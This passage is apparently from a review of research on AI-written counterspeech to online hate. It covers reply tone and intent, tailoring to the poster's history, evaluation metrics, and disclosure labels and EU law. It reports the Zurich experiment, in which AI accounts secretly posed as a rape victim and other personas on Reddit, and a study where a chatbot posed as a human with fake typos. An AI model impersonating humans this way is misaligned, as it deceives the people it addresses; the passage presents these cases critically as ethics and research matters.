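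The example is also a statement of fact, so the two intents can overlap. A bot's best affective reply may look much like a cognitive one, with the facts chosen to make readers care about the target rather than to prove the poster wrong. Some participants wanted the two intents combined. One thought a harsh emotional reply would be more persuasive after factual reasoning, and the researchers suggest a friendly appeal to feeling could calm people before an argument. The study couldn't test either sequence because each reply was a single short paragraph with one intent.

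Participants read no replies from people, so their remarks about human solidarity were predictions. They might have found "I stand with nurses" a little empty from a stranger too. But they raised this objection to the bot without being asked, and it is one reason empathy could work worse for a disclosed bot than for a person.

### Questions that want an answer

In the interviews, participants distinguished between genuine questions and rhetorical ones. "Have you ever looked up whether men or women have more fatal crashes?" is a genuine question, or at least can pass for one, because the poster could look up the answer. "Aren't you embarrassed to be sneering at half the population?" leaves the poster only the choice of admitting embarrassment or fighting back. Participants felt genuine questions encouraged reflection, especially when they introduced new information. They often found rhetorical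 questions rude or untrustworthy, though some thought an angry one could be forceful.

Wang and colleagues put genuine and rhetorical questions in one category, so the effect of sentence form is an average over replies that participants considered very different. Their data can separate the two only roughly, by tone. Friendly questions are more likely to be genuine and sharp ones more likely to be rhetorical, so if the distinction mattered, questions should have done better in a positive tone. The researchers found no significant interaction between sentence form and tone for either quality (p = 0.492) or acceptance (p = 0.354). Participants may still be right that the two kinds differ, because a friendly question can also be rhetorical.

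The statistics don't support the researchers' conclusion that questions have the greatest potential when combined with cognitive intent. The interaction between sentence form and intent was close to zero for perceived quality (F = 0.02, p = 0.882) and not significant for acceptance (p = 0.665). Cognitive questions may well have scored better than affective ones, but there is no sign that turning a reply into a question helped cognitive replies more than affective ones.

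A friendly question that gives no information seems to be a poor choice. Participants tended to see the friendly affective questions as idealised appeals, too mild to condemn the post and not moving enough to create sympathy. Some still valued them as a reply to mild prejudice because the questions at least took the right side.

Participants also disagreed about whether it is wise to ask the poster questions. Some liked questions that exposed the poster's logic, while others feared that he would respond with more supposed evidence for the stereotype. The mock forum couldn't show which happens more often because no poster was there to answer and Civilbot couldn't ask a second question. If a poster answers "How do you know?" with confident false statistics, bystanders may think worse of the target than before.

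### Harsher from people than from a bot

Participants generally wanted Civilbot to be friendly, although they conceded that a sharp reply attracts more attention. Several worried that a hostile bot would make aggression seem normal, and some objected in principle to a machine attacking a human, particularly over a mild remark. Others thought hostility would escalate the argument or hurt targets who were reading. But some participants found a gentle answer to extreme hate absurd. One participant suggested playful sarcasm as a compromise, which invites the poster to tease the bot back.

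When participants wrote their own replies to the hateful posts, they tended to be harsher than they wanted Civilbot to be. They defended this by saying that a sharp reply makes posting hate less pleasant and can stop the poster from silencing the people he attacks. One participant also said that "my own harsher counterspeech helps me vent" but wanted AI to play a supporting role.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Civilbot's position. They argue that people expect it to be objective because it is a machine and represents the community's rules as the platform's official voice, whereas an ordinary user is entitled to be angry. This makes sense, but participants were also comparing replies they read with replies they wrote. They might have preferred politeness from everyone but themselves. Those who chose to comment may also have been the angriest, and they faced no real poster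 who could retaliate.

If the pattern holds on a real platform, a polite bot that gets bystanders to respond could make the thread less polite. More people would oppose the hateful post, but many would use the tone that participants didn't want from the bot.

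## Replies tailored to the conversation and the poster

Several Civilbot participants complained about replies that could have answered any prejudiced remark. One obvious remedy is to give the model more than the hateful post. In the experiment on X, Llama 3 received only the post, and its tailored replies did no better than stock messages and worse on some measures. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) gave a model the post, the earlier conversation and the poster's past comments, then asked thousands of people to rate its replies.

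### Thirty-six versions of one model

The researchers used a mid-sized version of Llama 2, the 2023 predecessor of Llama 3. They varied the text it was given before replying and its extra training.

Every version received the comment it had to answer and an instruction to act as a forum moderator and reply briefly and respectfully to hate speech. Some also received what came just before the comment in the thread. Others received the poster's history, either as ten earlier comments or as a short profile of the poster's writing style, vocabulary and interests. Another copy of Llama 2 generated the profile from twenty comments.

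The researchers used three sets of examples for the extra training. The first was MultiCONAN, a collection of hateful messages paired with replies. The second contained Reddit conversations in which people had written a reply to stop the abuse. The third held about 7,500 ordinary exchanges from five Reddit forums on US politics, and was meant to teach the model to sound like a regular user of those forums. Combining these options gave 36 versions.

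Each version answered the same 128 comments from the five political forums. Cima and colleagues chose comments that Google's Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most were obscene or insulting but did not attack a group. One reads, "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha." Although Cima and colleagues told the model that every comment was hate speech, the results apply more to rude political talk than to hate speech in the strict sense.

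The researchers describe the unmodified model's replies as generic, but the model was given the comment, so its replies were already tailored to the post. The study therefore compares degrees of tailoring. It does not include a prewritten message like the ones Bär and colleagues sent on X.

### What raters preferred

Because asking people to rate all 36 versions would have been impractical, Cima and colleagues used automatic scores to pick the best and worst version in each of three categories: those adapted to the forum or thread, those that used the poster's history, and those that did both. They added the unmodified model as a baseline and took 20 typical replies from each of the seven versions.

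They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group of 2,444 people saw only the toxic comment and the reply. Another group of 2,353 also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the poster. Each person rated 14 replies on five-point scales, judging whether each was adequate as counterspeech, relevant and truthful, and whether AI seemed to have written it. Raters also judged whether the reply would persuade the poster to return and be more civil, and whether it would steer the whole conversation back to civility.

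Among raters without context, the model given the thread and the poster's comments, but no extra training, beat the baseline on adequacy and on persuading the poster. Its advantages on relevance, truthfulness and steering the conversation were not significant. Among raters with context, the version given only the thread was significantly better than the baseline at persuading the poster, but the version given both the thread and the poster's comments was not. These raters did notice that the replies based on both were more personalised.

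Neither gain in persuasiveness therefore held up in both groups. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the poster's history, because both versions that used the history without the thread also had extra training.

Length may explain part of the result. The replies based on thread and history averaged 74 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 56 for the baseline. Longer replies can seem more thoughtful, and the writers in Ping and colleagues' study also thought their longer replies were more effective. Length is less likely to explain the result for the thread-only version, whose replies averaged 59 tokens.

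The raters hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Here it averaged 0.004. Roughly speaking, differences between the replies accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Averages over thousands of people can still reveal a real preference, but it may be tiny. Users probably wouldn't notice if a platform switched from the baseline to the best version.

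Raters were also guessing how somebody else would react. Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) originally reported the experiment in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, calling it the first success at generating effective tailored counterspeech. They also reported that people who used social media several times a day favoured the version that used the thread and the poster's history on both persuasiveness questions. The 2026 paper is more careful, describing the ratings as perceptions, pointing to the poor results on X, and acknowledging that no poster received any of the replies.

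Older raters gave the replies lower scores for persuasiveness and were also less inclined to think that AI had written them. The second finding doesn't fit well with Cima and colleagues' suggestion that older people may be warier of AI. They may just give lower ratings in general.

### Why extra training made the replies worse

All four versions with extra training did worse than the baseline on everything except seeming human. To find out why, Cima and colleagues checked all 128 replies from each version for three faults. They counted a reply as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5, and as degenerate if it was very short, was cut off or copied a long run of words from the comment. They called it "unframed" if it didn't address the poster as a moderator would, meaning it neither gave an instruction nor appealed to a norm.

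| Version | Average length in tokens | Unframed | Degenerate | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model (baseline) | 56 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Unmodified, with thread | 59 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unmodified, with thread and history | 74 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Trained on MultiCONAN and political forums | 19 | 80.5% | 26.6% | 13.3% |
| Trained on Reddit interventions, with history | 12 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 5.5% |
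| Trained on MultiCONAN and Reddit interventions, with history | 14 | 65.6% | 19.5% | 3.1% |
| Trained on MultiCONAN and political forums, with thread and history | 17 | 90.6% | 40.6% | 8.6% |

Some of the replies were useless. When a poster joked about the two letters that distinguish "Obama" from "Osama", the version in the last row answered, "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'."

In their first report, the researchers suspected that the model had been given too much information to combine well. Their later analysis is evidence against that explanation. The versions in the third and last rows received the same comments, threads and histories, but the third-row version never produced an unframed reply, while the last-row version did so 90.6% of the time.

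The training examples are a better explanation. MultiCONAN's replies usually argue against a claim without addressing the person who made it, and when the model was trained on that collection alone, 82.8% of its replies were unframed. The model learned from the political forums to chat, and sometimes to insult people, since about 19% of those examples were toxic. Giving the model a toxic poster's comments did not make the replies more toxic. Among the versions trained on the political forums, 7.6% of replies were toxic with the poster's comments and 9.9% without them.

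An unframed reply can still be good. "Migrants pay in more than they take out" would count as unframed, and at least one of the empathetic messages that Hangartner and colleagues used successfully on Twitter probably would too. One version with extra training answered a crude remark about forgiving and forgetting with "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful." The researchers list this as a failure, but it seems a fair response to a comment that wasn't hate speech.

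Raters found unframed replies less adequate. But within any one version, moderator-like wording barely predicted the ratings, so something else about the versions with extra training may have put people off. Those versions' replies were only about a quarter as long as the unmodified model's, which left little room to make an argument or be polite.

The replies people preferred were also formulaic. About 90% of the replies from versions without extra training contained a stock moderation phrase, and they resembled each other more than the other versions' replies did. After a poster called the Christian god a "genocidal lunatic", the version given the thread and the poster's history opened with "Hi there!", asked for respect for all beliefs and invited the poster to help build a welcoming community. Nothing in the reply obviously draws on the poster's past comments. Cima and colleagues conclude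 that raters were rewarding replies that sounded recognisably like a moderator. That may explain why raters preferred the model without extra training, but it is a weak argument for tailoring.

### Angry and joyful replies

Cima and colleagues used the software EmoAtlas to score each reply for eight emotions, then compared persuasiveness ratings by dominant emotion. Replies that mainly expressed trust or anticipation had the highest typical ratings. Angry replies scored significantly lower, and joyful ones also scored poorly, especially on steering the conversation. The researchers suggest that too much cheerfulness seems out of place in an argument.

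This evidence would be stronger if they had asked the model for angry and friendly versions of the same reply. Only 140 replies were rated, and anger may have been more common in replies from the model versions with extra training, which were also shorter and less polite. Moderators' phrases such as "let's work together" could also register as trust or anticipation. Wang and colleagues did vary tone deliberately in the Civilbot study and found no significant effect on average.

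The kind of abuse might matter too. Replies to attacks on someone's identity, the category closest to hate speech, were rated the most persuasive, and replies to sexually explicit comments the least, but these differences were not statistically significant.

### Why automatic scores disagreed with people

One way to compare two rankings of the seven versions is to count how many of the 21 pairs they put in the same order. The correlations that Cima and colleagues report imply that their two groups of raters agreed on 17 pairs. The automatic ranking agreed with the raters who had no context on 10 pairs, about what chance would produce, and with those who had context on only 6. When the researchers replaced a measure of shared words with BERTScore, which compares meaning, agreement with the raters who had context fell to 3 pairs.

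The scores rewarded the wrong things. Relevance measured how many words the reply shared with the toxic comment, so a reply could score well by repeating the poster's words. Readability favoured short words and sentences, and therefore curt replies. Diversity penalised a version for using the same polite formula twice. The adaptation score measured how much each reply differed from the baseline's reply to the same comment, so a much worse reply could score highly.

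The version with 90.6% unframed replies ranked best among those that used both kinds of tailoring. The two versions that people liked most had the lowest automatic scores in their categories. Raters saw them only because the researchers included the lowest-scoring versions as well as the highest.

Cima and colleagues suggest that the negative correlations might help predict human ratings. That seems optimistic given only seven versions, all chosen either for being extreme or as the baseline. It is safer to conclude that these scores are a poor guide to what people like.

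Using a language model as the judge does not reliably solve the problem. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models score up to 1,400 replies written by people, then compared the scores with five experts' ratings from *CSEval* (2025), a collection built for testing such judges. The best model's agreement with the experts was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When scoring replies one at a time, no model did better than chance at judging whether a reply was fit to use without editing.

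The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. When choosing the better of two replies to the same message, one of the strongest models had an average agreement of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. Agreement among several models could therefore easily mislead a researcher. Most of these models dated from 2024, so stronger ones may do better.

Software can do better at the narrower task of checking whether a reply uses a particular strategy. In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) trained classifiers to do this, then used them to rank six language models by how well the models followed instructions. The rankings closely matched those of human experts for denunciation, facts and pointing out hypocrisy, but not reliably for empathy. Such classifiers can check whether a model wrote a factual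 reply when asked to, but not whether the reply was good.

### Tailoring to the claim

A reply can also fit a post closely without using any information about the poster. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, built a system that searches 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union for passages relevant to a hateful message. A language model summarises three of them and uses the summaries to write a reply of at most two sentences.

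Twenty-six volunteers judged replies to ten hateful messages. They considered GPT-4o-mini's replies effective 73% of the time when the model had used the documents and 57% of the time when it hadn't. Three other models improved by 10 to 20 percentage points with the documents. The volunteers considered replies from MultiCONAN effective only 18% of the time, which may help explain why training on that collection did so little for Cima and colleagues' model.

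Damo and colleagues also compared volunteers who belonged to one of the attacked groups with those who didn't. Without the documents, members of these groups called the replies effective 43% of the time, compared with 53% for other volunteers. With the documents, the figures were 68% and 71%. The sample is small, and volunteers were again guessing about other people when they called a reply effective. Still, these studies rarely ask targets for their views, and here targets seemed to value facts at least as much as the other volunteers did.

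Other researchers tailor replies to the type of prejudice. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) describes a system that uses the category of hate and evidence against the claim. Thirty expert raters compared its replies with those of a Llama 3.1 model with extra training, and preferred the system's replies in 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), the model's prompt can spell out the stereotype behind a message, the trait it assigns to the group, and whether it presents that trait as true of all members, true of most or part of their nature. These details could matter a good deal for a factual reply, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every immigrant, but it takes statistics to refute a claim about most immigrants.

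### The privacy cost of a poster's history

The best field evidence on whether personal information makes a machine's reply more persuasive comes from an experiment on people who had not consented to it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports how University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. For some posts, a language model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

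Replies that used this information earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies based on the post alone, so there is no sign that profiling people achieved much. Extra training was again disappointing, as replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past earned one only 9% of the time. The analysis covered 478 posts in three groups, so it could have missed a benefit from profiling of several percentage points. The users had also asked to hear opposing arguments, which hateful posters rarely do.

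It did contribute to a scandal. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the personas the researchers' accounts adopted included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Most of the criticism concerned deception and the lack of consent. Anyone who wanted to use a hateful poster's history without alarming the poster would be tempted to deceive them and not ask for consent.

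Cima and colleagues used only public comments and sent no replies to anyone. They say they wanted to capture topics and writing style, not sensitive traits, and they instructed the model not to infer age, gender or other personal details when it wrote profiles. But the version that raters liked used the poster's actual comments, and its instructions did not include this rule.

A model can infer a lot about a poster from comments like these. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) asked language models to guess Reddit users' age, income and other traits from their comments. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time across 520 profiles. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that even much simpler software can detect some sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

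The comments that Cima and colleagues used came from all over Reddit, not just the political forums. A reply to a rude remark about a senator could therefore draw on what the poster had once written about a divorce or an illness. The poster might reasonably feel threatened if the reply mentioned it, and would otherwise have no way of knowing that a machine had read it. The same would happen to people whom the software had flagged by mistake.

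A poster's comment history is also often unavailable. Cima and colleagues started with 292 toxic comments and dropped 164 because the posters had written fewer than 20 comments in the period studied. Someone who opens a new account to abuse people has no past comments for a model to read.

The researchers recommend limits on profiling, human review, openness about the use of AI and a way for users to opt out. A platform could avoid much of the problem by giving the model only the thread, which everyone reading the reply can already see. Before adding the poster's history, the platform should have evidence that using it changes how posters behave. A slightly higher rating from strangers isn't evidence of that.

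## Whether readers recognise a machine's reply and what a label changes

Anyone running a counterspeech bot has to decide whether to tell readers that a machine writes the replies. The decision would matter less if readers could tell anyway. Readers often could recognise replies from older models, but mainly because those models had a distinctive style, which is fairly easy to change.

### Telling machine replies from human ones

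*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared 29,181 human replies to hateful Reddit posts with 54,136 replies from Llama 2. About half of the human replies came from ordinary users of 42 Reddit forums where hate speech was common. The study included these replies only if three classifiers all identified them as counterspeech. Crowd workers paid to answer hateful posts wrote the other half.

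Song and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell human replies from replies that Llama 2 produced in four ways. They then gave two research assistants the same task, with 100 replies from each method and 200 from people. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of machine replies a judge catches with the share of the judge's "machine-written" verdicts that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

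| How Llama 2 produced the reply | Classifier (F1) | Research assistants (F1) | Typical specificity, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a plain instruction | 0.99 | 0.96 | 3 |
| By writing several replies, from which software chose one | 0.99 | 0.96 | 3 |
| After training that rewarded a desired outcome | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| After extra training on existing replies to hate speech | 0.86 | 0.55 | 3 to 4 |

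In the last row, the assistants were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, yet they agreed with each other on 94% of their verdicts. They seem to have relied on a shared idea of how machines write rather than guessed, and that idea misled them almost half the time. Some of the confusion arose because the crowd workers often used stock phrases that sounded robotic.

One Reddit user wrote that he wouldn't help a feminist if she were on fire, because she had voted to let in "migrant hordes". Llama 2's reply objected to the idea that harming people is acceptable and recommended "promoting empathy, understanding, and constructive dialogue". A crowd worker answering a different post wrote, "Using that language doesn't help you make your point." Llama 2's reply is longer and more formal, and it doesn't address the insult to the woman or the remark about migrants. The human reply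 is blunter, but it would fit under almost any rude post. Song and colleagues give it as an example of human writing that the assistants found hard to classify.

Machine replies were slightly more polite, averaging 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 2.14 for human replies. That gap is far too small to tell whether a person or a machine wrote any single reply. Song and colleagues also conclude that machine replies are less specific, but this depends on which people they are compared with. Reddit users' replies often scored 4 or 5 for specificity, while crowd workers' replies typically scored 2.5, below those of Llama 2 with a plain instruction. Reddit users probably had something to say about the posts they chose to answer, whereas crowd workers were paid to reply and may not have.

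Song and colleagues treat sounding human as a factor in how well a reply works. Cima and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, since extra training made their model's replies worse in every respect except how human they seemed. A model can apparently pass for a Reddit user by writing the kind of curt, careless replies that Reddit users write.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on counterspeech from a current model. Studies of other kinds of text suggest that readers would now find a machine's reply harder to recognise. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed Americans short policy arguments written by GPT-4o. When the message named no author, 39% of readers thought a person had written it, 31% thought it was AI, and the rest were unsure. PsyPost's *Voters find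 AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* describes an experiment in which the AI's answers used more abstract nouns than the politicians', and readers didn't seem to notice.

### What people preferred in 2023

Readers may also care less about who wrote a reply than about whether it shows an understanding of the post. Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2023), in *What Makes Good Counterspeech?*, showed 29 people 60 hateful tweets, each with three machine-written replies under invented names and profile pictures. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, filled in templates with the group under attack and the claim the tweet implied. ChatGPT wrote without a template, in fewer than 40 words.

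Participants preferred ChatGPT's reply 40.9% of the time, GPT-3's 35.1% and GPT-2's 16.8%, and rejected all three in the remaining cases. When asked whether ChatGPT's replies would make targets feel better, they gave an average rating of 3.45 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Some complained that the replies contained platitudes, and others thought they were too soft for extreme hatred.

The templates could produce badly mistaken replies. In one tweet, a user complained that the English Defence League, a far-right group, had attacked Muslims but said nothing about black people. GPT-3 summarised the tweet quite accurately, then condemned it as hate speech "directed at EDL". ChatGPT answered with a few lines about inclusive societies. Thirteen of the 29 participants preferred GPT-2's reply, which at least identified the tweet as insulting to Muslims.

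Zheng and colleagues conclude that a reply's quality predicted whether people preferred it, but its perceived effectiveness did not. Their analysis doesn't really establish this, because it used only the ratings of the reply each person chose. It shows how preferred ChatGPT replies differed from preferred GPT-2 replies, not how preferred replies differed from rejected ones. For example, ChatGPT named the target less often than the other models, so its preferred replies scored lower on that measure regardless of what participants wanted.

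### Changing only the stated author

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same counterspeech labelled as human-written and as AI-written. The closest evidence concerns political arguments and conspiracy theories.

Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on 1,601 people. Each read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, including 89% of those told a person had written the message.

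Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose one point less with the AI label than with the human one, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27), and almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The results rule out a large penalty for the AI label compared with the human one, but not a moderate penalty of up to about three points, which would be nearly a third of the message's effect. Older readers did respond less well to the AI label.

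Studies that ask people to judge a message more often find that they rate it lower when they think AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when AI was the supposed author. That result shows how persuasive people found the arguments, not whether the arguments changed their minds.

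Two experiments on conspiracy theories measured changes in belief during a conversation, with conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then discuss it with GPT-4o over two rounds. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. The label made no significant difference, and neither did having GPT-4o write in a more human style.

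The word "expert" did not explicitly identify the writer as human. In comments afterwards, 45% of that group referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tried a similar method on conspiracy theories about COVID-19, with 554 people who disliked the vaccine. They expected the AI label to work better, because a machine might seem neutral and being corrected by one might be less embarrassing. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the replies. In the human-label group it posed as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a backstory, delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

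Instead, confidence fell more when people thought they were talking to a human (about 13 points) than when they knew it was an AI (7 points). Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference in belief change. However, participants rated neutrality after the conversation, and those who had just changed their minds may have rated whoever persuaded them more favourably.

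The human label's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a person. That left about 180, so roughly a third of the group had become suspicious despite the spelling mistakes. The AI group had no similar filter. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and dropping them would make the human label look better. If the 87 had changed as little as the AI group did, the advantage would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4. If they hadn't changed at all, it would be under 2.

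Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health matters more to people personally, and because people have become more negative about AI. Either could be true. Together, the three experiments suggest that an AI label weakens a factual message only a little on most subjects, and may weaken it more when readers feel strongly about the subject.

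### Why hate speech may differ

In all three experiments, the AI mainly offered evidence. A statistic about vaccines is just as true from a chatbot as from a journalist, and Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, whoever seemed to supply them. Many replies to hate speech instead tell the poster that he has hurt someone or that other people disapprove, which depends on there being a real person who is hurt or disapproves. Several Civilbot participants objected that there was no such person behind the bot's declarations of solidarity.

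There is also direct evidence that a reply's apparent author matters when the subject is racism. Munger and Cypris each sent the same words from accounts with different apparent races and numbers of followers, and found that the effect depended on the account. A disclosed bot has no race or social standing. An AI label might therefore do little to weaken a factual correction about immigrants and taxes, but greatly weaken a personal appeal such as "my friend gets messages like this". This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by sending both replies with and without the label.

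The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and they read the message or held the conversation in private, whereas a person who posts hate speech gets an uninvited rebuke in front of their followers. Being corrected in public by a machine could be more or less humiliating than being corrected by another person.

Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, but many people have firm opinions on immigration and religion. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has tested AI conversations on antisemitic conspiracy theories. It expected belief in these theories to be especially hard to change because prejudice can drive it and because it can be tied to a believer's religious or political identity. A poster whose identity is at stake has a stronger motive to look for a reason to dismiss the reply, such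 as its AI label.

### For and against telling readers

The main argument for disclosure is honesty, which matters especially for counterspeech because bystanders take a reply as evidence that at least one person in the community objects to the post. Participants in Cypris's study who saw other users challenge hateful comments became more inclined to think that people on that forum speak out. If those users had been hidden bots, the participants would have learned something false. A platform could use the same method to fake disapproval of strikes or vaccines.

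Supporters of disclosure can also argue that a machine may seem impartial. Ballot and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which committed Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were attributed to AI, and some Civilbot participants thought a chatbot more objective than an ordinary user. But this advantage seems fragile, and Ballot and colleagues' own experiment found the reverse. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the researchers led some people to see a chatbot as politically biased, and those people were less likely to call it persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger version of the treatment. If a bot regularly rebukes people for what they write about immigrants, critics will soon want to call it biased.

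The case against disclosure is that readers may dismiss a reply they would otherwise have considered. The Debrief reports an experiment in which 433 people rated health posts written by GPT-4. Labelling the posts as AI-generated made accurate ones seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. If labels had the same effect on counterspeech, they would do the most damage to accurate replies.

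The measured drawbacks of a label are mostly small, and they should be weighed against the risk that users discover unlabelled bots. Once users know that a platform has hidden bots in its threads, a hateful poster can dismiss any critic as a bot, including human volunteers. No experiment has measured that effect, but a scandal in 2025 showed how angry people can become.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

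The University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that these accounts posted more than a thousand comments. Their invented identities included a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison is scathing about the project but acknowledges that the researchers checked the comments for harmful content before posting them.

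The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that the benefits outweighed the risks. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish.

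The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier. Swissinfo describes it as one of four proposed tests and the only one that used AI bots. The committee warned that this test would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The researchers did not follow the advice, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), and the university has since promised stricter reviews.

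A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), a *Washington Post* reporter, that the wider project examined whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, a respectable aim similar to that of counterspeech. Other researchers, including Bär and colleagues on X, have also used undisclosed accounts without causing a comparable outcry. An account that posts about sunsets before objecting to a slur is deceptive, but less so than one that claims to belong to an assault survivor.

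One of the empathetic messages that increased deletion of posts in Gennaro and colleagues' experiment was about the writer's friend. A bot has no friends, so it would have to lie to make such a personal appeal. Designers can instead have it quote a real person who has agreed to be quoted, or report what people in the targeted group have said.

### What European law now requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems covered. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

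The guidelines appear to cover a bot that posts a single reply. They count one exchange as an interaction, even if the machine starts it, as long as the system can respond to people. People must be told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with a machine. An AI agent should also disclose on whose behalf it acts, which would let a poster know whether the reply comes from the platform, a charity or a government.

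The duty falls on the provider, which includes an organisation that builds a bot for its own use and runs it under its own name. A charity outside the EU could also be a provider if its bot's replies are meant for use in the EU. A simple program that sends stock phrases by fixed rules is not an AI system under the guidelines, so the duty would not apply to it. It is less clear whether the duty would apply to a bot like the one Bilewicz and colleagues ran, which found posts using machine learning and answered them with prewritten pieces of text.

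A provider need not disclose that a reply comes from an AI if this would already be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A bot called Civilbot might meet this test, but one called Greg would not. Disclosure is also unnecessary when a person properly reviews the AI's reply and sends it as the main participant in the exchange. The European Commission warns providers not to abuse this exception, which does not apply merely because someone could step in.

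Bystanders have weaker protection than posters because they read a bot's reply without interacting with it. In practice, a label on a public reply informs both. If the bot identified itself only in a private message to the poster, bystanders might have to rely on a different part of Article 50, which requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. That rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, and it is unclear whether the rule covers a two-sentence reply to a racist post.

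Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marking could help a platform find hidden bots, but it doesn't give readers a visible label.

The AI Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The guidelines give the example of an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, which would be impossible if participants had to be told which was the AI. A repeat of the Zurich experiment might therefore need no label under Article 50, even on a forum with many European users. Data protection law and research ethics would still apply, as would the forum's rules, which the Zurich researchers broke.

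## Hateful remarks made to a chatbot in private conversation

People also make hateful remarks to chatbots in private conversations. A reply there can't inform bystanders or reassure the target, so it does good only if it affects the user. The user has usually chosen to open the chatbot and knows it is a machine, so the question of whether to disclose that a machine wrote the reply rarely comes up. The conversation can also continue, which lets the chatbot respond to the user's reasons.

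Other readers can correct a bot's poor reply in a public thread, but nobody else is there to object if a chatbot agrees with a bigot in private. Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against violent extremism online, raises this concern in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026). ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) treats private conversation as both a risk and an opportunity, because users can test ideas and share grievances with a chatbot at length.

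### Insults aimed at the assistant

Early research on hostile users was mostly about abuse of the assistant itself, much of it sexual. These exchanges can do harm even though the assistant isn't a person. Many assistants had female voices, and UNESCO warned in a report that their submissive or flirtatious replies reinforced the idea that women are subservient.

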